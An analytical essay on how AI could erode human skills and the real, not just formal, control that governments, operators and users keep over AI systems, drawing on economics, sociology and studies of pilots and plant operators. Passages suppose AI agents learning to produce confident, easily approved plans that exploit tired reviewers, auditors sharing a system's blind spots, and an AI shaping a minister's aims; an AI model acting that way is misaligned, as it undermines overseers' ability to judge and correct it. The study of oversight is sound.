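If machines have taken over most of the work, 250 specialists who can check the machines may be enough. But specialists are divided among branches of the profession. With 25 branches of equal size, 1,000 specialists would mean 40 in each, and 250 would mean only 10. Those 10 would have to treat the difficult cases, inspect the machines and teach, and in some branches they may all be near retirement.

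### Cutting training before the machines are ready

AI can reduce the number of people who train for a job even before it can do that job, an effect that Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment".

A student considering a medical specialty that takes ten years of training would normally expect thirty years of specialist pay afterwards. If she believes that machines will do the job fifteen years from now, she can expect only five. She would be sensible to choose another career, although hospitals will need specialists like her until the machines arrive.

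Suppose that every student reasons this way, and that the machines always seem to be fifteen years off. People already in training keep the profession at 1,000 for ten years. Then nobody joins, and with 4% leaving each year, only about 450 specialists are left by year thirty. The machines have still not arrived, and anyone who starts training that year will not qualify until year forty.

Something like this could have happened in radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept training them. If they had stopped, they would have had too few radiologists in 2021.

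The example also shows that institutions do not always act on a confident forecast. A shortage also tends to raise pay, which attracts students again. But training a surgeon takes years, and a hospital that cannot find one in the meantime has a stronger reason to buy a machine that isn't quite good enough. A mistaken forecast that a job will disappear can therefore help to make it disappear. Governments could prevent this by paying for a minimum number of training places, as many already do for doctors, whatever students and employers expect.

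### When there are too few people to learn from

So far, the specialists who remain have been as good as their predecessors. But the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that a small group may also become less skilled, because it has fewer outstanding people to copy.

Henrich's example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at least 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and many fish bones in the island's older sites, but almost none in sites from roughly the last 3,500 years. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and their tools were much simpler than those on the mainland. Henrich thinks the island had too few people to maintain its most difficult skills.

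In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the last one. Most fall short, because copying is hard. A few do better than the person they copied, through luck or a good idea. The best of them then becomes the model for the next generation. The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. If *N* people try, average skill changes in each generation by

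$$\Delta \bar z = -a + b\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Here *a* measures how far a typical learner falls short, and *b* measures how much learners differ from one another. The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the type of probability curve Henrich uses. Skill grows if the second term is larger than *a* and declines if it is smaller. The population at which it stays the same is

$$N^* = e^{\,a/b - 0.577}$$

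If *a* is seven times *b*, the threshold is about 616 people. A group of 1,000 would improve from one generation to the next, while a group of 250 would get worse. With these invented figures, the shrinking profession would cross the threshold after about eighteen years, long before it reached its final size. A simpler skill, with *a* four times *b*, would need just 31 people.

In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read disputes the Tasmanian example. He argues that differences in hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on environment than on population size, and that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their way of life. On this view, people who stopped fishing may have had better food, and a skill people drop because they no longer want it is not much of a loss.

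Vaesen, Collard and colleagues raise a more general objection in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). The model works because everyone copies the best person, but in many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, so population size matters much less. They also find the archaeological and anthropological evidence for a link between population and technology unconvincing. Other evidence favours Henrich. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies and found that those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones.

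The dispute about Tasmania may never be settled, but the objection about copying also applies to modern professions. A trainee surgeon learns from whoever is on duty at her hospital, who is rarely the best surgeon in the country, though she can watch the best surgeon on video. Good records and good teaching make copying easier, which lowers *a*. If they reduced it from seven times *b* to five times, the threshold would fall from 616 people to 83, and the 250 remaining specialists would be enough to maintain the skill. Whether a profession keeps a skill therefore depends heavily on how much of it can be recorded.

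### What the records leave out

Nuclear weapons are a good test, because governments have kept detailed records of how to build them and had strong reasons to preserve the knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers to find out what the documents left out.

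Much of it was tacit knowledge, which people have not put into words and perhaps cannot. Designers used computer programs to predict how a weapon would explode, but the programs simplified the physics, so someone had to judge whether a prediction was believable and whether a new design was similar enough to tested ones to be trusted. Designers had learned to judge this by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their own predictions with the results of real tests. A newcomer with the same programs and documents would not have known when to doubt them.

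The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to this account. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies about the first American bomb, and several British scientists had helped to build it, but both countries still had to work out a great deal for themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons, and the last experienced designers died without passing on what they knew, the world could partly lose the ability to make them. They call this "uninvention". Not every loss of collective competence is bad, and someone who favours disarmament might welcome this one.

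It is hard to know how far the argument extends beyond nuclear weapons, whose designers worked in secret and in small numbers, and could rarely test what they made. A bridge engineer, by contrast, can read published work by thousands of others. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that advances in other fields can make a task easier for people who lack the old knowledge. Better computers, for example, can replace some of a designer's guesswork.

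AI might preserve more than paper can. A hospital could film every operation for ten years and record the surgeons' remarks, and a student could ask an AI system about any moment in the recordings. But the film would not show how hard an experienced surgeon was pressing, or what she noticed and decided to ignore. An AI system might learn to do the operation from the same material, but people currently cannot turn what it has learned into a complete set of instructions for a human surgeon.

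A skill with good records and a few living teachers is much safer than one with only one of the two. The skills most at risk are those such as judging whether a computer's answer is plausible, because people learn them mainly by doing the work they are most likely to hand over to computers.

### When individual losses become a collective loss

Losing a skill reduces collective competence only if society still needs that skill. Hardly any engineers can now work quickly with a slide rule, and bridges are no worse as a result. But doctors still need to be able to recognise adenomas, at least while AI tools miss some of them. Even if a tool became better than any doctor, somebody would have to be able to verify this and notice if the tool got worse. A society can therefore still need some people with a skill, even if it needs fewer than before.

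The loss of skill must also reach the people who would otherwise make up for it, such as teachers, inspectors and reserve specialists. This is more likely when everyone adopts the same tool at the same time. All four Polish clinics introduced theirs within three weeks. If every clinic in the world had adopted the tool at the same time, Zhou's colleagues at Stanford could not serve as a comparison, and nobody would know what doctors used to find without it.

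A profession loses a skill only if too few new people learn it for so long that those who have it retire. A generation of trainees who never learn to work alone could therefore do much more harm to the profession's future than an expert whose attention slips for three months, which does little, even if every current expert stayed fully skilled. So the experiments on students and programmers bear more directly on collective competence than the colonoscopy studies do, although the experiments are shorter and involve less important tasks.

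For a society to lose a skill, the records must also leave out something essential. Otherwise people can relearn the skill from a book, and the society still has it in the sense that matters.

Even then, the loss of one profession's skills in one country would fall far short of enfeeblement. AI makes a wider loss easier to imagine than earlier machines did, because the same few systems can do legal, medical and engineering work all over the world. Students in all these fields might also hear the same forecasts about AI and lose interest in their subjects at the same time. But no study has yet measured a loss of collective competence through AI, even in one profession. To measure one, researchers would have to count how many people can do the work unaided and how many more learn to each year, and test whether the average practitioner has got worse.

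## Whether formal control survives the loss of competence

In the invented country where nobody understands the power grid anymore, the ministry still has the legal right to overrule or replace the AI system that runs it. Writers disagree about how much control that right gives. Some say it survives in name only. Others say nobody controls a machine that nobody understands. A more hopeful view is that people without expertise can control experts by judging their results and dismissing those who fail, as voters and patients try to do.

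### The master and the official

Early in the twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy* that a political master always faces trained officials as a "dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true of kings and parliaments, and even of a people that had the right to remove its officials but lacked their knowledge.

Officials can increase their advantage in knowledge through secrecy. According to Weber, they prefer a poorly informed parliament and resist its attempts to gather expert knowledge of its own. Even absolute monarchs had this problem. Weber says Frederick the Great's angry decrees abolishing serfdom in Prussia came to nothing because officials ignored them as a dilettante's passing ideas. Frederick's problem was slightly different from a lack of expertise, since he understood what serfdom was. He lacked information about estates he would never visit,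 and he relied on the officials who were ignoring him to provide it.

On Weber's account, experts get power over their master from knowledge that the master cannot check. He did not think that being needed was enough to give people power. Some economies could not have managed without slave labour, but the slaves had no power. So a country could depend completely on an AI system without the system being in charge.

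In the milder version of the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, people still vote and are nominally sovereign. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is, and AI systems then implement much of the resulting law. Suppose voters elect a party that promised cheaper electricity. The minister asks an AI system to draft a law, parliament passes it, and the system that runs the grid applies it. The votes were free and the law was validly passed, but no human worked out whether it would make electricity cheaper. If prices rise, the minister will also rely on an AI system to explain why.

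AI systems could also be more obedient than Frederick's officials. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems under human control will not build power bases or defy orders out of conviction. A king with such a system might have freed the serfs. An ignorant ruler's position therefore depends both on how often he or she can check the expert and on how closely their aims agree. A model from economics separates these two factors.

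### How power moves while the law stays the same

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws much the same distinction between formal and effective control, which it calls formal and real authority. The model was meant for companies, where directors often approve whatever the managers propose, but it also fits a minister and an AI system.

The minister (the "principal") can choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates them, and at least one would do so much harm that nobody would pick at random. The minister learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the AI system (the "agent") learns this with probability *e*. If the minister knows, she picks the project that suits her best, which is worth 1 to her. If only the system knows, it recommends the project that best fits its own aims, which is worth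 a fraction *a* of that to her on average. She approves it because it is better than no project. If neither knows, no project goes ahead.

The system in effect makes the decision whenever it knows and she doesn't:

$$P(\text{system decides}) = (1-E)\,e$$

Leaving aside the cost of her own investigations, the minister can expect

$$U = E + (1-E)\,e\,a$$

Suppose the system finds the answer 95% of the time, so *e* = 0.95. With a department full of engineers, the minister understands 80% of the decisions. After they retire and nobody replaces them, she understands 10%.

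| | *E* = 0.8 | *E* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minister decides | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| System in effect decides | 0.19 | 0.855 |
| Nothing happens | 0.01 | 0.045 |
| Minister's expected payoff if *a* = 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Minister's expected payoff if *a* = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

In both columns, the law lets the minister overrule the system whenever she likes, but the system's share of the decisions rises from 19% to 85.5% because she no longer knows when she should overrule it. The share of her payoff she loses depends on how far their aims agree, and is about a tenth if *a* is 0.9 and about two-fifths if it is 0.5. Her influence over decisions shrinks by the same amount in both cases, but she has less reason to notice when the system's aims are closer to hers.

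These figures hold *e* fixed. In the full model, a subordinate works harder when his superior interferes less, because she is less likely to throw out his proposal. Suppose close supervision had kept *e* down to 0.5. With *a* at 0.9, the minister's payoff would have been 0.89 when she understood most decisions and 0.87 when she understood few and *e* had risen to 0.95, so her ignorance would have barely reduced it. Human subordinates may well respond like this, but it is harder to see why an AI system would investigate less thoroughly because someone might overrule it.

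A more serious limitation of applying the model to a minister like this is that it assumes *a* is positive and that the principal knows it. Suppose the system's favourite projects harm her on average, with *a* at −0.5. Her payoff is −0.33 if she approves them all and 0.10 if she rejects everything she hasn't understood herself. So even an ignorant minister has to find out whether the system's aims are close enough to hers, and she cannot do that by reading proposals she doesn't understand.

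A minister who lacks expertise need not approve everything her officials propose. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who can verify the agent's evidence can refuse to approve anything until the agent rules out the harmful projects. A minister who could never design a substation can still insist on proof that a proposed one won't catch fire. But she, or someone she trusts, has to be able to tell proof from confident assertion. She may also have to press her officials for the evidence. In the model, a subordinate whose aims are far from his superior's has reason to withhold information that would help her investigate, because she might use it to overrule him. Weber describes officials who keep secrets in much the same way.

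*E* can also fall while everybody's competence stays the same. A superior who takes on more subordinates has less time for each. Aghion and Tirole also show that the more urgent a decision is, the more likely she is to approve it without checking. If a decision about the grid must be made within seconds, a ministry with fifty excellent engineers may still approve almost everything unchecked. A fully competent country can therefore keep formal control but lose real control, and training more engineers would not fix this.

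### What somebody has to understand

The debate over autonomous weapons produced a stricter standard, meaningful human control. Supporters of the standard worried that a soldier who presses a button whenever a machine prompts him does not really control the weapon. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that an autonomous system must meet to be under such control.

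The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or the relevant facts were different. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very accurately, apparently because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a grid system that has always kept the hospitals supplied might have learned to favour districts with high demand at night, where the hospitals happen to be. If the country built a hospital in a district with low demand at night, the system might cut it off.

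The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who helps to design or use the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

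Neither condition requires anyone to operate the machine, or even to be near it when it acts. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree. In its account, tracking depends less on who works the controls than on whether the system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons. So a minister who knows nothing about electricity could have meaningful control of the grid through a few engineers who do.

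Even if a society keeps enough engineers to preserve its collective competence, it could still lose meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly what a weapon cannot do but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they have all the knowledge and all the responsibility, but no individual has both, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

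Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the theory deliberately leaves vague how much the one person has to understand. It might be enough to know how a system usually behaves, or the person might need expert knowledge of its inner workings. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that machine learning on large datasets produces systems whose workings are opaque to developers as well as users. If tracing required somebody to understand those workings, hardly any such system would be under meaningful human control today, even if nobody had lost any skill.

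Wood and Rebera think people can use opaque systems responsibly if they know roughly what the systems do and have good practical judgment, which comes from experience and training. A person who only has to approve each step may have neither, or may be far too slow, as any human would be in high-frequency trading. Wood and Rebera also doubt that a second machine could fully take over supervision. They argue that human judgment cannot be reduced to rules, because engineers would otherwise have programmed it already. This argument is unconvincing for systems that learn from examples, because nobody wrote their abilities down as rules either. Their case for practical judgment is more useful, but such judgment is among the skills people are most at risk of losing when machines do the work.

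If no human understands a system even in outline, the tracing condition fails by definition. But meaningful human control is partly a theory of responsibility, and people might have power without such control. A system that nobody understands could still respond to people's reasons and change course if they changed their minds. People would then get what they wanted, but they could not know whether this would continue in a new situation, just as nobody could have told from the classifier's high score that it was relying on the snow.

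Even a system that tracked human reasons perfectly would have to make some decisions itself because, as Kozlovski points out, reasons do not always favour a single option. A new power line might have to cross either a forest or a village, with good reasons on each side and no common scale for weighing them. If the system always makes these choices, people will have given up a large part of politics, even if it never misunderstands them.

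### Controlling an expert by results

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, first published in 1942, the economist Joseph Schumpeter (2006) denied that the people rule even in a democracy. He defined democracy as a method in which politicians gain the power to decide by competing for votes. In his view, the people choose who governs and do little else, because on most issues they have no definite opinion to impose.

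Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, accepts Schumpeter's low opinion of voters for the sake of argument, including his remark that they take less trouble over politics than over a game of bridge. Ingham replies that people can control a decision without having any opinion about it. An autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank at will might know nothing about monetary policy and have no view on it. But if he came to want a particular policy, he would tell the banker, who would adopt it for fear of losing the job. The autocrat therefore has control even while he leaves the policy to the banker, as a rider does who lets the horse go where it likes.

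An observer might find it hard to distinguish this autocrat from a minister whose authority is only formal. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that subordinates may not propose what they expect a superior to reject. The count is zero both for the autocrat, because his banker anticipates his wishes, and for the minister, because she cannot follow the system's proposals and so never overrules it.

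Ingham's argument shows that an ignorant ruler can still control whether an instruction is followed. The autocrat can order an interest rate of 2% and see that he gets it. Controlling an outcome is harder, because if he orders low inflation without high unemployment and gets high levels of both, he has to decide whether the banker was incompetent, disobedient or unlucky. He could have complete control of the interest rate and still ruin the currency, so effective control also requires some way of judging the banker's work.

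How hard it is to keep control without competence depends on the aim. Weber observed that an occupying army can take over a country's administration just by changing the officials at the top, and the administration then runs as smoothly as before. The occupiers do not need to understand the tax code, because they can count the money. Schumpeter thought that people could judge commercial products just as directly, and that no advertisement would sell a bad cigarette for long. But he saw no equally good safeguard in politics, where the public often cannot experiment at its leisure and at moderate cost, and the effects of a decision are harder to interpret.

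Patients are somewhere in between. A patient can tell whether a broken arm has healed, but not whether it would have healed better with another surgeon. Suppose 2% of one surgeon's patients die after a certain operation and 4% of another's. An inspector would need data on more than 1,100 operations by each surgeon to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. No patient has that evidence, but a health service with good records might, if it also knew which surgeon took the sicker patients. So when ordinary people seem to judge an expert by results, they are partly relying on other experts.

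Rare failures are even harder to judge. If a well-run grid has a 1-in-200 chance of a catastrophic blackout each year and a badly run one has a 1-in-50 chance, their chances of going ten years without one are 95% and 82%. A minister therefore learns very little about how well her grid is run from ten years without such a blackout.

### Four competences that control may need

People who argue about whether non-experts can control experts often fail to distinguish between the ability to do a task, to judge the result, to replace whoever does it, and to form their own aims about what it should achieve.

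| Competence | What it means for the grid | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Balancing supply and demand without the AI system | Control can survive if people can still judge and replace the system |
| Judging the result | Telling good management from luck, and a true report from a false one | People keep bad systems and dismiss good ones |
| Replacing the agent | Having another system or a crew ready, and being able to switch to it | The threat of dismissal is empty |
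| Forming one's own aims | Deciding whether hospitals or factories come first in a shortage | People approve aims that somebody else has chosen |

Deskilling usually threatens the ability to do a task, and rulers have always managed without most of that ability themselves. But doing a task often teaches people to judge whether it is done well, and somebody has to do the work if the ministry switches the system off. A country that loses its last practitioners may therefore also lose the people who could check the system's work or take it over.

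Ingham's autocrat could replace the banker easily because other economists wanted the job. Weber explains a monarch's power over individual officials the same way, since others were always waiting for promotion. But he thought the administration as a whole would be hard to replace, because if it stopped working, improvised replacements could hardly manage the chaos. A ministry might similarly be free to change AI suppliers every year but have much less say over whether to use AI at all, because it could not run the grid without it.

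The cost of switching determines how much bad service people will put up with. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who lets a subordinate act and can later reverse the decision at a cost, much as a legislature can remove a president by impeachment. She steps in only if she stands to gain more than the reversal costs. Suppose replacing the system that runs a country's grid would cost £10 billion in disruption. A supplier could then cost the country £9 billion more than a rival over the life of the contract and still keep it. As dependence deepens and the cost of switching rises, a supplier can impose larger losses without being replaced.

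Dismissal also works differently on a machine. The banker obeys because he fears losing his job. An AI system may have no such fear, although the company that sells it could lose contracts. People can still use dismissal to weed out bad systems, as voters weed out bad governments, but only after failures that they notice and survive. Schumpeter granted that the public may show good sense in the long run, but replied that history is a succession of short-run situations, any of which may change the course of events permanently. Voters can punish a government for a recession at the next election, but they might not survive to punish one that trusted a faulty missile warning.

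Ingham's test also has a weakness when applied to people's aims. Suppose the minister asks an AI system what the grid should be for. It recommends the cheapest possible supply, explains why, and she agrees. She would have got something else if she had wanted it, so on the test as it stands she has control. But the system may have shaped the discussion so that she would never want anything else. Schumpeter thought that much of politics worked this way. He argued that politicians and interest groups use advertisers' methods to create the popular will they then claim to carry out, which he called a "manufactured will".

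Ingham therefore adds a second requirement, that popular control amounts to popular rule only if no person or group has dominating control over public opinion. Influence alone is harmless enough, since everyone gets their opinions partly from others, and Ingham sees no reason to expect domination where political competition is genuine. That seems reasonable when rival parties tell voters different things, but it would be much less reassuring if voters asked the same few AI systems which party's claims to believe. Forming their own opinions is also the competence that people most need to keep. Someone else can inspect the grid for them, but if someone else decides what they want, their formal control no longer serves any purpose of their own.

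### When every adviser makes the same mistake

People who cannot judge an expert's work can ask another expert. Weber describes rulers who kept councils of specialists, partly so that the experts would check one another. He also thought that a constitutional king often had more influence over the administration than an absolute monarch, because the king learned from public criticism what his officials would not tell him.

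A minister can do the same with AI advisers if they do not all make the same mistakes. Suppose she puts yes-or-no questions to three advisers, each of whom is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right 97% of the time. Now suppose the advisers share a weakness that makes all three wrong on the same 8% of questions. Each is still right 90% of the time, because each makes fewer errors separately.

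| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each adviser is right | 90% | 90% |
| The majority is right | 97% | 92% |
| All three agree | 73% | 94% |
| They are wrong when all three agree | About 1 time in 730 | About 1 time in 12 |

When the advisers share the same errors, a second and third opinion add almost nothing. The advisers also agree more often, which will probably make the minister more confident when she has less reason to be. She can't tell from their answers whether their errors are shared. To find out, she would have to check their answers to questions where the correct answer was already known, and see whether they got the same ones wrong.

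Buying systems from three companies would not guarantee that their errors were independent, since the companies might train them on similar material in similar ways. Human experts share errors too, especially if they went to the same schools and read the same journals, but a profession usually includes a few people who trained elsewhere or disagree on principle. A ministry that relies on machines may have to pay to keep a source of disagreement, perhaps an older system built on different methods or a small team that works without AI. That spending would look wasteful as long as the different sources agreed.

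### When the judging is delegated too

If the minister cannot compare her advisers' answers herself, she might ask an AI auditor to do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this, since AI decisions may be too complex for people to review without more AI.

An auditor can help a great deal, but much less if it shares the system's blind spots. Suppose that 10% of the grid system's plans contain a serious error and that an independent auditor catches nine out of ten of them. Only 1% of plans then go ahead with a serious error. But if the auditor has the same blind spot as the system for four-fifths of those errors, and catches nine-tenths of the rest, about 8% do. In either case, the minister receives much the same stack of certified plans.

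Somebody therefore has to judge the auditor, and if a third machine does it, somebody has to judge that machine too. The chain can end when the outcome shows whether the auditor was right. If the auditor certifies a forecast of tomorrow's demand, the minister can wait a day and compare the forecast with actual demand. Where the outcome would come too late, or would be a disaster, testers can hide 100 known errors among the plans and count how many the auditor finds. If it finds them all, the testers can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 3% of errors of that kind.

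The minister can read a score of 100 out of 100 without knowing anything about electricity, so a test like this lets a whole government judge the auditor with the help of a few competent people. But those people have to know enough to invent realistic errors, and to keep inventing new ones as the grid changes. If the last of them retired, the ministry could keep running the old tests, and the auditor might pass every year by finding faults in equipment that the grid no longer uses.

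## What happened where authority outlasted expertise

Plant operators, pilots and civil servants have kept the right to overrule a machine or a contractor while becoming less able to use it well. Some had lost a skill. More training would have done little for others, who still had the skill but lacked the time or information to apply it. These cases are less extreme than a country losing everyone who can check its power grid, which has not happened yet.

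### The operator in the control room

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained how this can happen in industrial plants run by computers. A designer who considers human operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the computer and taking over when it fails.

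Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator can raise the temperature of a process smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After several years of only watching, an experienced operator may have become inexperienced again. If a reading then looks odd, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last adjustment. They also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

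Operators must also understand the process well enough to invent a response to an unfamiliar fault. Bainbridge argues that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works, and struggle to recall it if they seldom use it. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring the new automated plants. Bainbridge reports a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

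Even a skilled operator may lack the information needed to take over suddenly from a computer. People who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who takes over from a computer starts without that feel and, in an emergency, may have no time to develop it.

Watching is hard too, because experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log may not keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

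Even a skilled, alert and well-informed operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the company automated the work because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgment should override the computer's. Bainbridge concludes that the operator has "an impossible task". That seems right about checking decisions as the computer makes them, though an operator may still be able to tell the next morning that a batch came out wrong.

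Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies. Practice does not help with failures that unfold within seconds, which need a reliable automatic response. If designers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thinks nobody should build the plant. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual, which probably kept them in practice.

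### Pilots with the computer switched off

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how well sixteen working airline pilots could fly without automation. The pilots flew Boeing 747-400s and had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. In a simulator, each flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which a pilot gives up on a landing and climbs away. A second pilot did routine jobs on request but did not point out mistakes.

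The pilots could still steer by hand. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the flight director shows a pilot which control movements to make). Without either, the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed on 15% of occasions during the arrival, compared with 8% when using the autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant.

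Keeping track of the flight was harder. Airline pilots normally rely on a flight management computer, which follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. All sixteen pilots had trained to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it. When they had to do it in the simulator, only one completed the flight without a significant error.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
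|---|---|
| Tuning in to a radio beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Following the final approach course | 4 |
| Identifying the point at which to give up on the landing | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flying the right heading afterwards | 6 |

Almost all of them could still work the equipment. Their more serious errors were failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

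Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the system that warns pilots about faulty instruments, then made some instruments fail. When an altimeter gave false readings, all sixteen pilots said something was wrong, but only eleven visibly compared it with the other altimeters, which were working, and twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, fifteen pilots trusted the readings until they got a warning that the aircraft was about to stall. Eight of them set off the warning at least four times.

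Lack of information contributed to the airspeed failure, since no instrument in the cockpit gave the true speed. In the altimeter failure, the correct reading was easy to see, so lost skill is a more likely explanation, as it is for the navigation errors. The study cannot prove this, because it tested each pilot only once and nobody knows how well they would have done ten years earlier.

About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they closely follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they stop paying attention to it. With only sixteen pilots, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.83, and people who are easily distracted may have been worse navigators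 all along.

*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, found that steering by hand suffers as well. It had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The two studies may be compatible, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, whereas the later study averaged each pilot's deviation from the correct path and so could detect a decline too small to be dangerous. Automation may not be the only cause, because long-haul pilots also make only a few flights a month.

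Some airlines now encourage pilots to turn off the automation occasionally, according to Inside Science. The type of practice probably matters. In Casner's study, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better when the instruments failed, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

### Officials who have to overrule an algorithm

Governments use algorithms to help make decisions such as who gets bail or benefits, and many require an official to oversee the result. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies. Some prohibit decisions made by an algorithm alone, some require that officials be free to reject its advice, and some require that officials' involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all of them rest on the unexamined assumption that people can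 provide this oversight. The evidence suggests that people are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong.

Green also objects that these policies make it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. An agency can promise that an official will catch the algorithm's errors, and when the official misses them, the agency and the vendor can avoid blame. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

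Many officials may never have been able to spot an algorithm's mistakes, so lost skill is not the obvious cause here. Green has also pointed to lack of time, telling the Financial Times that human overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted by the Ford School, 2025). An official with sixty cases to review in an eight-hour day would have eight minutes for each, which is too little time for even a great expert to reinvestigate a benefit claim.

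Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review the case and decide whether to approve it. This would move the main judgment from an official with eight minutes to people with several months, but they would still need advice from someone who could tell good evidence from bad and did not work for the agency or the seller.

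### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as finding files, editing them and running programs, and often asks its user for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this kind of supervision makes people worse at supervising. In the short term, users develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over time, they lose the skills they would need to judge the agent's work.

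Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and collected no new data. The evidence they cite for their main claims varies a good deal.

| Claim | Evidence cited | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI for a long time lose skills | Studies of other work, including the Polish colonoscopy study | Measurement, though not of people supervising agents |
| Users mistake fluent writing or citations for accuracy | Studies of people using chatbots | Measurement |
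| Users approve requests without paying attention | Sources including a post by Anthropic, an anonymous guide to coding agents and a study of bored drone operators | Mostly companies' and practitioners' accounts |
| Supervising coding agents is dull and tiring | Posts by people who do it | Self-report |
| Careless approvals could train agents to encourage more of them | How companies train and evaluate AI systems | Argument |

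The last claim is that users could examine plans even less if a company treats their approvals as a sign of success. Tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, so training on those approvals could teach the agent to produce more such plans. Researchers have measured parts of this process, such as people's preference for AI systems that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues present the full feedback loop only as a possibility.

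Other research supports the claim about approval fatigue better than the claim about skill. Software workers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Others chose to check less when little was at stake, which may be sensible. These are self-reports, and people who have stopped paying attention may not notice that they have.

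*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without review, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the user was approving. A request to run a program called "setup", for instance, looks routine, but the name doesn't show what the program will do. These counts cannot show how often approvals go wrong, because they leave out sessions that nobody reported.

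Lack of time and lack of information explain most of this. If an agent makes 300 requests in a session and each takes twenty seconds to check properly, the user needs 100 minutes to check them all. An expert programmer would have the same problem as a beginner, and neither could see inside the setup program without opening it.

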